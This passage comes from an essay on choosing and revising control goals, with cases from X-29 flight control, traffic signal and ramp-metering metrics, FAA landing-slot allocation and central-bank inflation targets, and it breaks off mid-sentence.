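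The standard military specification required a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees. This gain margin means that the loop's gain can double or halve without the aircraft becoming unstable. The phase margin means that the loop can tolerate up to an eighth of a cycle of extra lag.

Stein's calculation needs only three numbers: p = 6, an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second, and good performance up to 3 radians per second. Suppose S rises steadily to a peak M at 3, stays there until 40, and is 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

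M = exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73.

At its worst frequencies, the feedback enlarges errors by about 73 per cent. This peak of about 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees, and guaranteeing 45 degrees would require a peak of at most 1.31. Giving up good performance altogether would lower the peak only to 1.60. Stein designed a controller with roughly this shape, and its phase margin was 35 degrees.

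Several teams tried to design a controller for the X-29 using the most advanced methods of the day, but none met the specification. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) quotes Stein's recollection that the teams "argued for years" about what one or another of them was doing wrong. The aircraft flew only because the programme obtained special relief from the specification. In Grauer's reconstruction of its flight models, the phase margin at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet was 35 degrees, enough to tolerate about 43 milliseconds of extra delay. A margin of 45 degrees would have allowed 55 milliseconds.

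Stein concluded that the teams should have done the calculation first. This fits the case for early goals quite well, since it only adds a check, after the goal is stated, that somebody could meet it. But Grauer, who works at NASA, rechecked the numbers and found that this check is harder than it seems.

Stein attributed the limit of 40 radians per second to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer found that the airframe began to bend only at about 70 radians per second, and that the computers were fast enough. In the model he examined most closely, the limit came from the actuators together with the control law. The available bandwidth was about 40 with the part of the control law that compensates for lag, and about 16 without it. So one of the three numbers in the calculation depended on the controller that the engineers had not yet designed. Grauer thinks that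 anyone doing the calculation before the design began should probably have used the actuators' own limit of about 20. That gives a peak of nearly 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of 19 degrees, well below the 35 degrees the aircraft achieved.

The calculation also gives only a lower bound on the phase margin, so a peak of 1.73 ensures at least 34 degrees but doesn't rule out 45. In one of Grauer's six models, at Mach 0.7, the peak was 1.8 and the phase margin was exactly 45 degrees. The design teams' repeated failures are therefore an important part of the evidence that 45 degrees was out of reach at the hardest flight conditions, and the teams could not have had that evidence before they tried. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for design.

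### Problems that change as people work on them

In both of these cases the engineers at least knew what kind of goal they had. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" that planners facing many public problems don't know even that. They called such problems wicked, in contrast to the tame problems of chess or much of engineering.

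A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because the information needed to state it depends on how someone proposes to solve it. "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask what causes low income. If the cause is a weak regional economy, the problem concerns investment, and if it is a lack of skills, the problem concerns schools. Each proposed solution requires different facts and a different measure of success. A planner who fixed the measure first would already have chosen among the solutions, perhaps without noticing.

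Rittel and Webber added that such problems have no natural end. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and then call the result good enough.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He described design without final goals and compared it to oil painting. The painter starts with some intention, but each brushstroke changes the pattern on the canvas, which suggests a new aim for the next. Simon thought social planning could work the same way. People cannot foresee the future well enough to fix its final state, and whatever they build mainly sets the starting conditions for their successors. He therefore valued plans that leave later generations with many choices.

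This is partly right, and it applies well beyond social planning. But the painter has a goal at every stroke, even if it lasts only a minute. Without one, the painter would have no reason to put the paint in one place instead of another, and there would be nothing for the new pattern to improve on. Wicked problems have goals too. According to Rittel and Webber, the parties judge the same plan good or bad depending on their interests, so there are several sets of good outcomes and no agreement on which to use.

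A definite goal also helps people learn from a disappointing result. Suppose a controller's owners dislike what it does. If it met its stated goal, the goal is wrong; otherwise, either the controller is at fault or the goal is infeasible. Without a stated goal, they couldn't tell these cases apart, and wouldn't know whether they needed a better design or should reconsider what they want. Doyle's example is instructive only because the controller provably did what the formula specified.

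This reply defends a weaker claim than people usually make for setting goals early. Each round of design must start with a goal, but the goal can change from one round to the next.

### Corrections and excuses

If goals may change, someone who fails to meet a goal can always change it. The engineers of the X-29 and the agents in S2C both ended up with less than their specifications required, and it would be useful to know when accepting less is reasonable.

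Part of the answer is to have one person propose a change to the goal and another approve it. Jackson and Zave held that the customer should determine the requirements. Engineers often know best what a plant can do, so they should provide the evidence, but they also have the most to gain from an easier target. Bosworth and Cox's design program let the designer change the minimum margins at will to see what could be gained by accepting slightly less stability. That is a sensible way to explore the trade-off, provided that someone else approves the final margins.

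The evidence for changing a requirement matters more than whether the change raises or lowers it. NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to make a quieter boom, began with the same generic military margins as the X-29, and its engineers also had trouble meeting them in some flight conditions. Grauer reports that the requirements were then lowered after an engineering analysis, because the generic figures are meant to cover an aircraft's whole life cycle, whereas the X-59 is a demonstrator with a particular mission. This reason can be checked without knowing how any design scored, by asking what the margin was for and whether the X-59 needs it, although the timing looks suspicious because nobody seems to have raised the point until the figures proved hard to meet.

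Stein's calculation, despite its faults, was mostly about the aircraft. By contrast, S2C has a rule that relaxes the lowest-priority targets when no controller can meet them all, but the only evidence for this is that one solver failed. That is weak evidence of what another method could do on the same plant.

A simple check is to apply the new goal to old designs. If 35 degrees is now acceptable, then any design rejected earlier for reaching only 40 deserves a second look. People who resist that second look probably want to pass one particular design. A change that makes the current design fail is rarely an excuse. When theorists added stability margins to the goals of optimal control, controllers that had been optimal became unacceptable.

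The later work on the X-29 changed the goal in both directions at once. At first the engineers were unsure of their models, so they put stability ahead of handling and limited how quickly the nose could pitch. Pilots found the aircraft sluggish. Flight tests then confirmed or corrected the models, and since the margins were partly there to cover errors in the models, Bosworth and Cox could justify relaxing them in favour of agility. They wrote the new goal as a cost function:

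cost = resonance error + (pilot effort error)/7 + penalty.

The first two terms measure how far the aircraft is from ideal handling, and the 7 makes degrees comparable with decibels. The penalty is 10,000 if the gain margin falls below 6 decibels or the phase margin below 40 degrees, and another limit covers the speed of the control surfaces. A design that is 2 decibels and 14 degrees from the ideal scores 4, while one with perfect handling and a phase margin of 39 degrees scores 10,000. Doyle's cost function lacked this protection. The control law flying at the time fell short of the new standard on handling, so the change did not make its designers' work look better.

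If a goal is changed, the old figure should stay on record next to the new one. Gera wrote in January 1986 that the X-29 had so far met or exceeded its goals for stability margins, though the more critical flight conditions were still to come. That result is more impressive if the goal was 45 degrees than if it was a lower figure agreed later. A record such as "missed 45 degrees, flew at 35 with permission" would make clear which goal was met.

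People can also decide in advance what would make them stop and reconsider. The X-29 team had a ground rule that if flight data differed unexpectedly from predictions, they would stop expanding the test programme until they understood why. They set this rule before they knew which results they might be tempted to explain away. The rule concerned predictions, but a team could adopt a similar one for goals by listing at the start the findings that would reopen the specification.

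This helps only if people can revise the goal and try again. Rittel and Webber thought that wicked problems seldom allow this, because a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Wiener's machines pose the same difficulty because they finish acting before anyone can step in. In such cases people have to revise the goal in simulation beforehand, and a simulation reveals only what its model includes. The Trident submarine surfaced in a simulation that included rough seas, while its designers could still change what they asked for.

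## Traffic control and the choice of whose delay counts

Engineers can undo a bad signal timing overnight, so traffic lights avoid the worst problem with motorways and war machines, which is that mistakes are hard to reverse. But many people with different aims use the same junction at once, and a controller that minimises a single number has to combine their aims into that number.

### The cycle with the least delay

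A fixed-time traffic signal repeats a cycle in which each road gets a turn of green. In 1958 F. V. Webster worked out how long the cycle should be to give vehicles the lowest average delay:

C = (1.5L + 5)/(1 − Y).

C is the cycle length in seconds, and L is the time lost in each cycle while one stream stops and the next gets moving. Y measures how busy the junction is. For each green phase, the engineer divides the rate at which cars arrive in the busiest lane by the rate at which a queue there would drain on green. Y is the sum of these ratios.

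Cars can move for only C − L seconds of each cycle and need Y × C seconds, so the cycle must last at least L/(1 − Y). At exactly that length the junction has no slack. Webster's formula for the average delay on one road, which Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, reproduce, shows why some slack is worth having. Its two main terms are

d ≈ C(1 − g/C)² / (2(1 − xg/C)) + x²/(2q(1 − x)),

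where g is the green time, q is the rate of arrivals, and x is the arrivals as a share of the most that the green can serve.

The first term is the delay if cars arrive evenly. A queue builds during red and drains during green, and longer cycles have longer reds, so this term grows with C. The second term is the extra delay from random arrivals, which leave cars still waiting at the end of some greens. It grows without limit as x approaches 1, which happens when the cycle is close to its shortest workable length. A third term, which Webster fitted to simulations, typically changes the total by about a tenth.

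Webster's rule gives roughly the cycle length that minimizes total delay. Suppose L is 10 seconds and two roads each carry 630 cars an hour in a lane that can discharge 1,800, so that Y = 0.7. With all three terms of the delay formula included, the average delay is 44 seconds for a 40-second cycle and 31 seconds for a 120-second cycle. The rule gives a 67-second cycle, which has an average delay of 24 seconds, almost exactly the minimum.

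If Y rises to 0.9, the rule gives 200 seconds. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* warns that the rule becomes less appropriate as Y approaches 1, and that engineers meant it to minimise delay to cars at isolated junctions.

The formula leaves out pedestrians. If two roads share a 200-second cycle equally, each gets 95 seconds of green, and a pedestrian who just misses the signal waits at least 105 seconds. A bus counts as one vehicle whether it carries fifty people or none. The average also doesn't show how the delay is distributed.

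### Five cars on a side road

Suppose five cars are waiting on a side road, and traffic on the main road will ease in two minutes. Holding the five until then causes 5 × 120 = 600 car-seconds of delay. Letting them out now would stop 30 cars for 25 seconds, which adds up to 750 car-seconds. A controller that minimises total delay therefore holds the five cars.

The fewer the cars on the side road, the longer they can wait. A single car can wait 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, before holding it causes as much delay as stopping the main road. A controller that plans only two minutes ahead could hold even the five cars indefinitely if the main road stayed busy. Every two minutes it would again compare 600 seconds of delay from holding them with 750 from stopping the main road, because it doesn't count the time drivers have already lost. Planning further ahead helps here because a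 controller that must eventually stop the main road might as well do it at once.

Long waits can also be dangerous. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) notes that drivers often regard them as unfair and run red lights, which leads to accidents.

One repair is to limit how long any car waits. A 60-second limit would get the five cars out but add at least 150 car-seconds to the total delay. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses related limits on how long a light may stay green and how often the controller may skip a road's turn. But a limit on waiting can be impossible to meet. With two equally busy roads, Y = 0.9 and L = 10, the shortest workable cycle is 100 seconds, with 55 seconds of red for each road. No controller could then keep every wait below 50 seconds without letting the queues grow.

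Another fix is to give delay on the side road more weight. Any weight above 1.25 lets the five cars go first, but the weight sets how much one driver's delay counts relative to another's, and somebody has to defend it to drivers on the main road. Squaring each wait avoids naming a favoured road. The squared waits add up to 72,000 for the side road and 18,750 for the main road, so the side road goes first. Total delay is again 150 car-seconds above the minimum.

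Counting people instead of vehicles may help or harm the side road. Suppose each car carries one person and one of the five vehicles waiting on the side road is a bus carrying 40 people. Holding them for 120 seconds adds 44 × 120 = 5,280 person-seconds of delay, so they go first. If the bus is on the main road instead, stopping that road adds 1,725 person-seconds, and the five cars on the side road could wait almost six minutes before stopping the main road would reduce total delay. The controller needs to know how many people are in each vehicle, which ordinary road detectors can't measure.

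A less obvious choice is where to start counting each car's delay. Cars on a main road may have already lost time at several earlier lights. If the controller includes that time, the main-road cars' delay outweighs that of cars on the side streets. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore counts only the delay at the current junction, in a simulation of seven junctions in Atlanta.

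### Rewards for signals that learn

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and learns to choose those that bring a high reward. The reward is a number that the designers define, so it serves as a cost function with the sign reversed. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions. About a quarter rewarded nothing but short vehicle queues, and only two of the 44 included pedestrians.

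Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained the same learning software on the same simulated crossroads with four different rewards, three times each. The averages were:

| What the reward favours | Waiting (s) | Queue (vehicles) | Vehicles through | Travel time (s) | CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
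| Low waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Short queues | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| A fall in waiting time | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 | 16.2 |
| High average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 | 14.3 |

The controller rewarded for low waiting times produced by far the longest waiting times. It also had the shortest average travel time of the four controllers, so anyone who judged them by travel time alone would choose the worst one. The average was probably short because it covers only vehicles that completed their trips. The figures are consistent with a controller that gives one road nearly all the green time, so that a few hundred cars pass quickly and the rest hardly move.

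The goal itself doesn't seem to be at fault. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the waiting time at successive steps. The first reward is −w at each step, and the third is the fall in w since the step before. The software counts each later reward slightly less, by a factor γ = 0.99 per step. Over a long run, the third reward then adds up to

w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …).

Maximizing either reward means minimizing the discounted sum of waiting times, so the same controller is best for both. Yet training with one reward produced 320 seconds of waiting, and training with the other produced 4.4. Most of the difference must come from how well the software learned from each reward.

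Choosing between the third and fourth rewards is closer to a real choice of goal. Rewarding speed gave about 12 per cent less CO₂ but nearly four times as much waiting. However, each reward had only three runs, and the gap in CO₂ is only about as large as the spread between runs.

For mixed traffic, Mundane and colleagues multiplied each vehicle's speed by its mass. By this measure, slowing a 12,000-kilogram bus counts as much as slowing 60 motorcycles, whether the bus is full or empty. Mass may be a reasonable proxy for the fuel a vehicle burns in accelerating, but it is a poor proxy for the number of people on board.

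Other designers have built protections for side-road traffic into the reward. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds waiting time to a penalty on queues so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely. According to the paper, the extra term can make rewards vary so much that controllers at neighbouring junctions fail to coordinate. *DeCoR* (2026) makes the penalty for extreme delays grow exponentially, for pedestrians as well as vehicles. Zhang and colleagues penalise the number of delayed people, including pedestrians and bus passengers. In seven simulated scenarios in Melbourne, their controller delayed fewer people than the alternatives did, though they had trained it to reduce that number.

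### Metering the way onto a freeway

A ramp meter is a signal on a freeway's entrance ramp that lets vehicles on a few at a time. Its purpose is to keep the freeway just below the density at which traffic breaks down. Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville, in *ALINEA*, introduced one of the simplest rules for setting the rate:

r(k) = r(k − 1) + K(ô − o(k)).

Here r(k) is the number of vehicles per hour that the meter admits during interval k. The measured occupancy, o(k), is the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector just past the ramp, and ô is its setpoint. On the ring road in Paris, the setpoint was 29 per cent and K was 70 vehicles per hour for each percentage point. If the detector reads 32 per cent, the meter cuts the rate by 210 vehicles per hour, and it keeps cutting for as long as the reading stays too high. The rule accumulates error, as some of the governors do,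 so it can correct for a lasting disturbance. In Paris, the flow from the ramp differed by about 180 vehicles per hour from the rate the controller set, and the loop corrected for the difference.

Engineers want a high flow of traffic, but the same flow can occur in light traffic and in a jam, which require opposite responses from the controller. Occupancy is a better measure because it distinguishes the two. Papageorgiou and colleagues add that the best occupancy seems to vary less with the weather than the freeway's capacity does, in line with Skogestad's first rule for choosing a controlled variable.

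The ALINEA equation has no term for the people waiting on the ramp. In Paris, a separate override admitted more vehicles when the queue was close to reaching the street.

In *C-EQ-ALINEA*, Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026) simulated Amsterdam's ring road and compared delays at its ramps. ALINEA cut the average across ramps from 283 to 179 seconds, but one ramp still averaged 330 seconds and another 48. METALINE, which coordinates the ramps, had a slightly worse average of 186 seconds but did slightly better on the delay at the worst-off ramp, the evenness of delays between ramps, and the average weighted by each ramp's traffic. The choice between them depends on which of these four measures matters most.

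Riehl and colleagues also proposed a version of ALINEA in which neighbouring ramps share information. Its best variant beat both others on all four measures, with an average of 125 seconds. But about 9 per cent fewer vehicles set off in that simulation than with no meters. Vehicles that never set off add nothing to the recorded delay, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Turning off the meters in the Twin Cities

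By 2000, Minneapolis and St Paul had about 430 ramp meters. The control strategy put the freeway first and set no limit on ramp waits. In *Metering Motoring* (Streets.mn, 2014), the transport researcher David Levinson recalls waits of more than 20 minutes at some ramps, and engineers who did not see ramp delay as an important measure. The chief engineer for the meters told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route were "the people who I would encourage to change jobs or change houses". In May 2000, the state legislature ordered an experiment in which the meters would be turned off.

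Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* compared five weeks with the meters on, from 11 September, with five weeks with them off, from 16 October. Without meters, freeway volume fell by an average of 9 per cent and peak throughput by 14 per cent. Freeway travel times rose by 22 per cent, or 2.5 minutes over about nine miles. Crashes rose from 261 to 476, which was 26 per cent more than the 377 expected from shorter days and worse weather. That 26 per cent depends heavily on the seasonal correction, because the experiment had only one period with meters and one without.

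Drivers who used metered ramps also saved an average wait of 2.3 minutes, nearly as much as they lost on the freeway. Cambridge Systematics estimated the yearly benefit of the meters across the region:

| Effect of the meters | Amount per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved | 25,121 hours | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay avoided | 2.6 million hours | $25.4 million |
| Crashes avoided | 1,041 | $18.2 million |
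| Emissions avoided | 1,161 tons | $4.1 million |
| Extra fuel burned | 5.5 million gallons | −$8.0 million |

Ordinary travel time accounts for less than 1 per cent of the $40 million total. Judged by travel time alone, the meters had mostly moved delay from the freeway to the ramps. The case for the meters rested on fewer crashes and more predictable journeys.

Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, found that the meters helped long trips more than short ones. In surveys of users of the four freeway corridors studied, support for keeping the meters as they had been fell from about 20 to 10 per cent during the shutdown. Support for modifying them rose from 60 to 70 per cent, and support for turning them off permanently stayed at about 20 per cent.

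In 2002 Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) adopted limits on waiting at ramp meters. Its *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives them as four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways, with no queues backing up onto other roads. The engineers still tried to maximise the freeway's throughput, but now with these limits as constraints.

Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, estimated how the new system changed delay by simulating two freeways on three afternoons each. Total delay on the ramps was 63 to 81 per cent lower than under the old strategy, but total delay on the ramps and freeway combined was 31 to 133 per cent higher. One of the freeways had more total delay on all three afternoons with the new meters than with none.

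This probably overstates how much a four-minute limit slows the freeway. The longest wait at one ramp fell from 22 minutes to 38 seconds, far below the limit, while at another it was still 7.6 minutes. A controller that held cars longer at the first ramp, within the limit, might have kept the freeway moving better.

Shorter waits had already proved popular before the new system came in. For an interim period after the shutdown, the meters ran only four hours a day and let vehicles through faster. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that traffic and safety stayed worse than before the shutdown, yet support for a complete shutdown fell from 21 per cent in 2000 to about 14 per cent in 2001, which it attributes to the shorter waits. Drivers apparently cared about ramp waits in a way that total delay doesn't measure.

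### From drivers' delay to miles driven

Officials in the Twin Cities kept the old measure and added a limit, but California replaced the measure. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, public agencies must analyse whether a new building or road would have a significant effect on the environment. *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, from LCI, the state's planning office, explains that agencies used to check whether a project would delay cars at junctions and on nearby highways by more than a certain amount. Engineers call this measure level of service.

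A limit on delay at each junction can favour projects that cause more driving. A hundred flats beside a crowded downtown junction might push its delay over the limit, even if most residents walk to work. The same flats at the edge of the city might leave every junction within its limit while each resident drives 30 miles a day.

Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013, led California to replace level of service with vehicle miles travelled, the amount of driving that a project causes. The new measure took effect on 1 July 2020. The California Code of Regulations' *Determining the Significance of Transportation Impacts* states that a project's effect on car delay "shall not constitute a significant environmental impact", with an exception for projects that add road capacity. The City of Rolling Hills Estates' *Transportation Impact Analysis* describes this as a change from measuring how a project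 affects drivers to measuring the effects of the driving it causes.

The switch from level of service to vehicle miles traveled is a public change of controlled variable, and it changes whose interests count. The harm being considered used to fall on drivers stuck behind other drivers, and now falls on anyone affected by traffic, including people who never drive. According to ABAG's *Fremont SB743 Factsheet* (2022), the old measure did not support the state's goals of cutting greenhouse gases, developing other kinds of transport and mixing land uses.

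Vehicle miles are only a proxy for those goals. A mile in an electric car counts the same as a mile in a petrol car, and the measure does not count the delay to a bus stuck in traffic. Cities may still use level of service, which measures drivers' delay, in their own reviews of site access and traffic.

### Who lands first

Conant and Ashby did not list the "good" events at their airport, and such a list would have to address the order of landing. When fog or storms cut an airport's capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights on the ground before departure and assigns each a landing slot.

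Minimising total delay often doesn't determine which flight gets which slot. Suppose flights A, B and C are due at 9:00, 9:02 and 9:04, and the airport has landing slots at 9:00, 9:04 and 9:08. If they land in scheduled order, B is two minutes late and C is four. If B and C swap, C is on time and B is six minutes late. The total delay is six minutes either way, as it is for any order that fills every slot without requiring a flight to arrive early.

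Suppose aircraft B and C have a combined delay of six minutes whether they keep their scheduled order or swap places. In the scheduled order, B waits two minutes and C waits four. If they swap, B waits six minutes and C doesn't wait. Counting passengers favors the swap. If B carries 50 people and C carries 300, the total delay is 1,300 passenger-minutes in the scheduled order and 300 after the swap. But the people on B then wait three times as long because their aircraft is small.

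*A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) explains that the FAA traditionally served flights first-come, first-served and later moved to allocation by the airlines' original schedules. According to NEXTOR (2003), a university consortium for aviation research, the FAA first rations the slots by schedule, airlines then cancel flights or move them between their own slots, and the FAA reassigns slots to fill any gaps. An airline can swap two of its own flights, so the FAA doesn't have to decide whose passengers matter more. The FAA can't leave that choice to an airline when the flights belong to rival airlines.

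The procedure also encourages airlines to share up-to-date information. If priority depended on the latest estimated arrival time, an airline that reported a delay would lose its place, which would discourage reporting. Priority instead depends on the original schedule, which is already fixed, so an airline can report a delay honestly without losing its place in the first allocation.

Total delay does differ between allocations when nobody knows how long the bad weather will last. A flight from a nearby city can wait at its gate and leave soon after the fog lifts, whereas a flight from across the country has to leave hours earlier. Holding the short flights therefore wastes less time if the weather clears early. *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* proves that giving priority to longer flights minimises total expected delay under certain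 assumptions. Applied strictly, this rule puts nearly all the delay on people flying from nearby, for much the same reason that the five cars wait on the side road. The paper recommends a constrained version that gives up some of the saving to share the delay more evenly.

Schedules can be unfair too. The FAA exempts some flights from ground delays, which can favour the airlines that operate them. NEXTOR (2004) describes a remedy that counts the slots of exempted flights against their airline's share, so the airline's other flights absorb more of the delay.

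## Bank regulation and inflation targets

The FAA had to design its rule for landing slots around how airlines would react to it. Central banks and bank regulators always face the same problem, because the plant they control is made up of people and firms who read about the target and adjust. Bank regulators also have to protect financial stability, which has no agreed measure. Central banks' aim of stable prices is easier to measure, but New Zealand's officials still needed several attempts to write it down.

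### How New Zealand got its number

A central bank influences prices mainly through a short-term interest rate. Raising that rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows inflation after a year or more. New Zealand's inflation ran at about 10 to 15 per cent for most of the 1970s and early 1980s. McDermott and Williams write in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* that governments sometimes tightened policy but loosened it again when output and jobs suffered.

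In the late 1980s the government was reforming its public services by giving managers more freedom and holding them to measurable outputs, but the Reserve Bank's output was hard to define. Sherwin, in *Inflation targeting*, recalls suggestions to measure it by the money the Bank creates. These failed because nobody could find a stable relationship between that money and prices. Officials decided to judge the Bank by inflation itself.

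By 1988 inflation in New Zealand had fallen a long way, but the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that people were getting used to 5 to 7 per cent. In a television interview on 1 April, he announced that policy would aim for "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent", which surprised everyone, including the Reserve Bank. The Bank then added a percentage point to the top of the range because the price index overstated inflation. Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025) quotes the head of the Bank's monetary policy unit, who said the range came about "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off".

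Douglas meant the announcement itself to affect the economy. If workers and firms expect 6 per cent inflation, they build it into wages and prices, which helps to bring it about. An inflation target can therefore start to work before the bank changes interest rates, provided people believe it, whereas a thermostat's setting has no effect on a room until the heater responds.

### Index, range and horizon

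In March 1990, the minister and the Bank's governor signed an agreement, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). It defined price stability as annual inflation of 0 to 2 per cent and required the Bank to reach that range by December 1992.

New Zealand's consumer price index (CPI), the obvious measure of inflation, included the cost of mortgages. Suppose mortgage interest makes up 5 per cent of the index and the mortgage rate rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Interest payments rise by a tenth, which adds half a percentage point to measured inflation. A bank that raised interest rates to reduce inflation would see measured inflation rise at first, and might raise rates again. The agreement kept the CPI "for practical purposes" but required the Bank to publish a second index that outsiders could check, with rents in place of these housing costs. If the two differed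 by half a point or more in 1992 or 1993, the governor could renegotiate the target.

A change in sales tax, a large movement in export or import prices, a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease could also reopen the target. The Bank could then allow the direct effect on prices, but not the effect of any wage claims that might follow. The next agreement, in December 1990, instead required the Bank to calculate how far such shocks had pushed inflation off target. The Bank found it increasingly hard to decide which items to exclude. McDermott and Williams, who both worked there, write that this left it open to criticism that it could manipulate the calculation to meet its objective, although it received little such criticism.

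The target range was also narrow. Inflation stayed inside it from 1991 until June 1995, when bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables and inflation reached 2.2 per cent. Interest rates affect prices slowly through spending, but much faster through the exchange rate, which changes the price of imports. Sherwin thought that treating the target as a hard limit may have shortened the Bank's planning horizon, because the exchange rate's direct effect on prices mattered more for keeping inflation within the range. A narrower range also requires more active policy, which makes interest rates, the exchange rate and perhaps output more variable.

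The target then changed repeatedly, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* and McDermott and Williams record:

| Year | Inflation target | Horizon | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0 to 2% | by December 1992 | none |
| 1996 | 0 to 3% | each year | none |
| 1999 | 0 to 3% | each year | avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
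| 2002 | 1 to 3% | average over the medium term | as in 1999 |
| 2012 | 1 to 3%, with a focus on 2% | average over the medium term | adds regard for the soundness of the financial system |
| 2018 | as in 2012 | average over the medium term | adds support for maximum sustainable employment |
| 2023 | as in 2012 | average over the medium term | drops the employment objective |

The public had come to expect inflation near the top of the range, and the focus on 2 per cent was meant to lower those expectations. The employment objective is still in dispute. In July 2026 the New Zealand First leader, Winston Peters, favoured bringing it back, according to interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (2026).

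### Inflation and output in one formula

Economists usually write the central bank's goal as a quadratic cost,

L = (π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²,

where π is inflation, π* is its target, y is output and y* is the most that the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The weight λ sets how much the bank cares about output. The economist Lars Svensson called policy strict if λ is zero and flexible if it is larger.

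Suppose a rise in oil prices puts inflation 2 points above target. The bank can bring it back within a year by holding output 3 per cent below y*. Or it can take two years, leaving inflation 1 point too high in the second year and output 1 per cent too low in both. If we add up the squared deviations over the two years, weighting those of output by λ, the total is 4 + 9λ for the fast route and 5 + 2λ for the slow one, so the slow one is better if λ is more than 1/7. Lengthening the horizon, as New Zealand did, has much the same effect as raising λ, but nobody has to justify a particular value of λ.

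The formula also needs a value for y*, which no instrument measures. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* sets an inflation goal of 2 per cent but sets no number for employment, because its maximum level is "not directly measurable". The unemployment rate is a poor substitute because, as McDermott and Williams point out, it can fall when firms are hiring or when discouraged people stop looking for work.

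The Fed's own estimates show the danger of setting a fixed target for unemployment. Powell (2020) reports in *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review* that between 2012 and 2020 its policymakers lowered their median estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate from 5.5 to 4.1 per cent, because unemployment kept falling while inflation stayed low. If the Fed had adopted 5.5 per cent as a setpoint, it would have spent years trying to raise unemployment for no benefit.

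### The Fed's average

In August 2020 the Fed changed its inflation goal. Jerome Powell, then its chair, explained that interest rates were already low and could not go much below zero, so the Fed might be unable to cut them enough in a recession. If inflation fell below 2 per cent in bad times and never rose above it in good times, it would average less than 2 per cent. People would come to expect lower inflation, and interest rates would fall with their expectations, leaving even less room for cuts.

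The Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020) marks up the new statement against the old one. The new statement committed the Fed to seek "inflation that averages 2 percent over time". After inflation had been below 2 per cent for a long time, the Fed would probably aim moderately above 2 per cent for a while. Some steam-engine governors similarly accumulate error, but they do so in both directions, whereas the Fed promised to make up only for inflation that had been too low.

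Powell said that no formula defined the average, but the choice of period makes a large difference. After four years of 1.5 per cent inflation, an average of 2 per cent over five years requires 4 per cent in the fifth. The same average over eight years requires only 2.5 per cent in each of the remaining four. Both policies fit the statement. A symmetric rule would also have been drastic after high inflation, requiring ten years at 1 per cent to offset five years at 4 per cent.

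Within months, inflation began rising to its highest level in 40 years. The Fed eventually raised its policy rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. In August 2025 it dropped the promise to make up for past shortfalls in inflation and returned to flexible inflation targeting at 2 per cent. Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, said that the planned overshoot had "proved irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither intentional nor moderate.

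The averaging goal probably wasn't the main reason the Fed acted late. Most other central banks also expected inflation to fade quickly, including many that had never adopted an averaging goal. But the goal suited the previous decade's problems of low inflation and low interest rates, and Powell conceded that the 2020 statement's focus on them may have caused confusion about how the Fed would respond to high inflation.

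Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, reaffirmed the 2 per cent goal in October, when inflation had been above it for close to six years (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). The Fed may still change how it pursues that goal. The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review as rates remain unchanged* (2026) lists the central bank's approach to inflation among the subjects of a review that Warsh began in June.

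### A central banker with the wrong goal

This assumes that the central bank should have the same goal as the society it serves. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does.

A simplified version of the model shows why. People agree on wages first, based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. A supply shock s, such as a drought, then hits the economy, and the banker chooses inflation. Output, measured from its normal level, is

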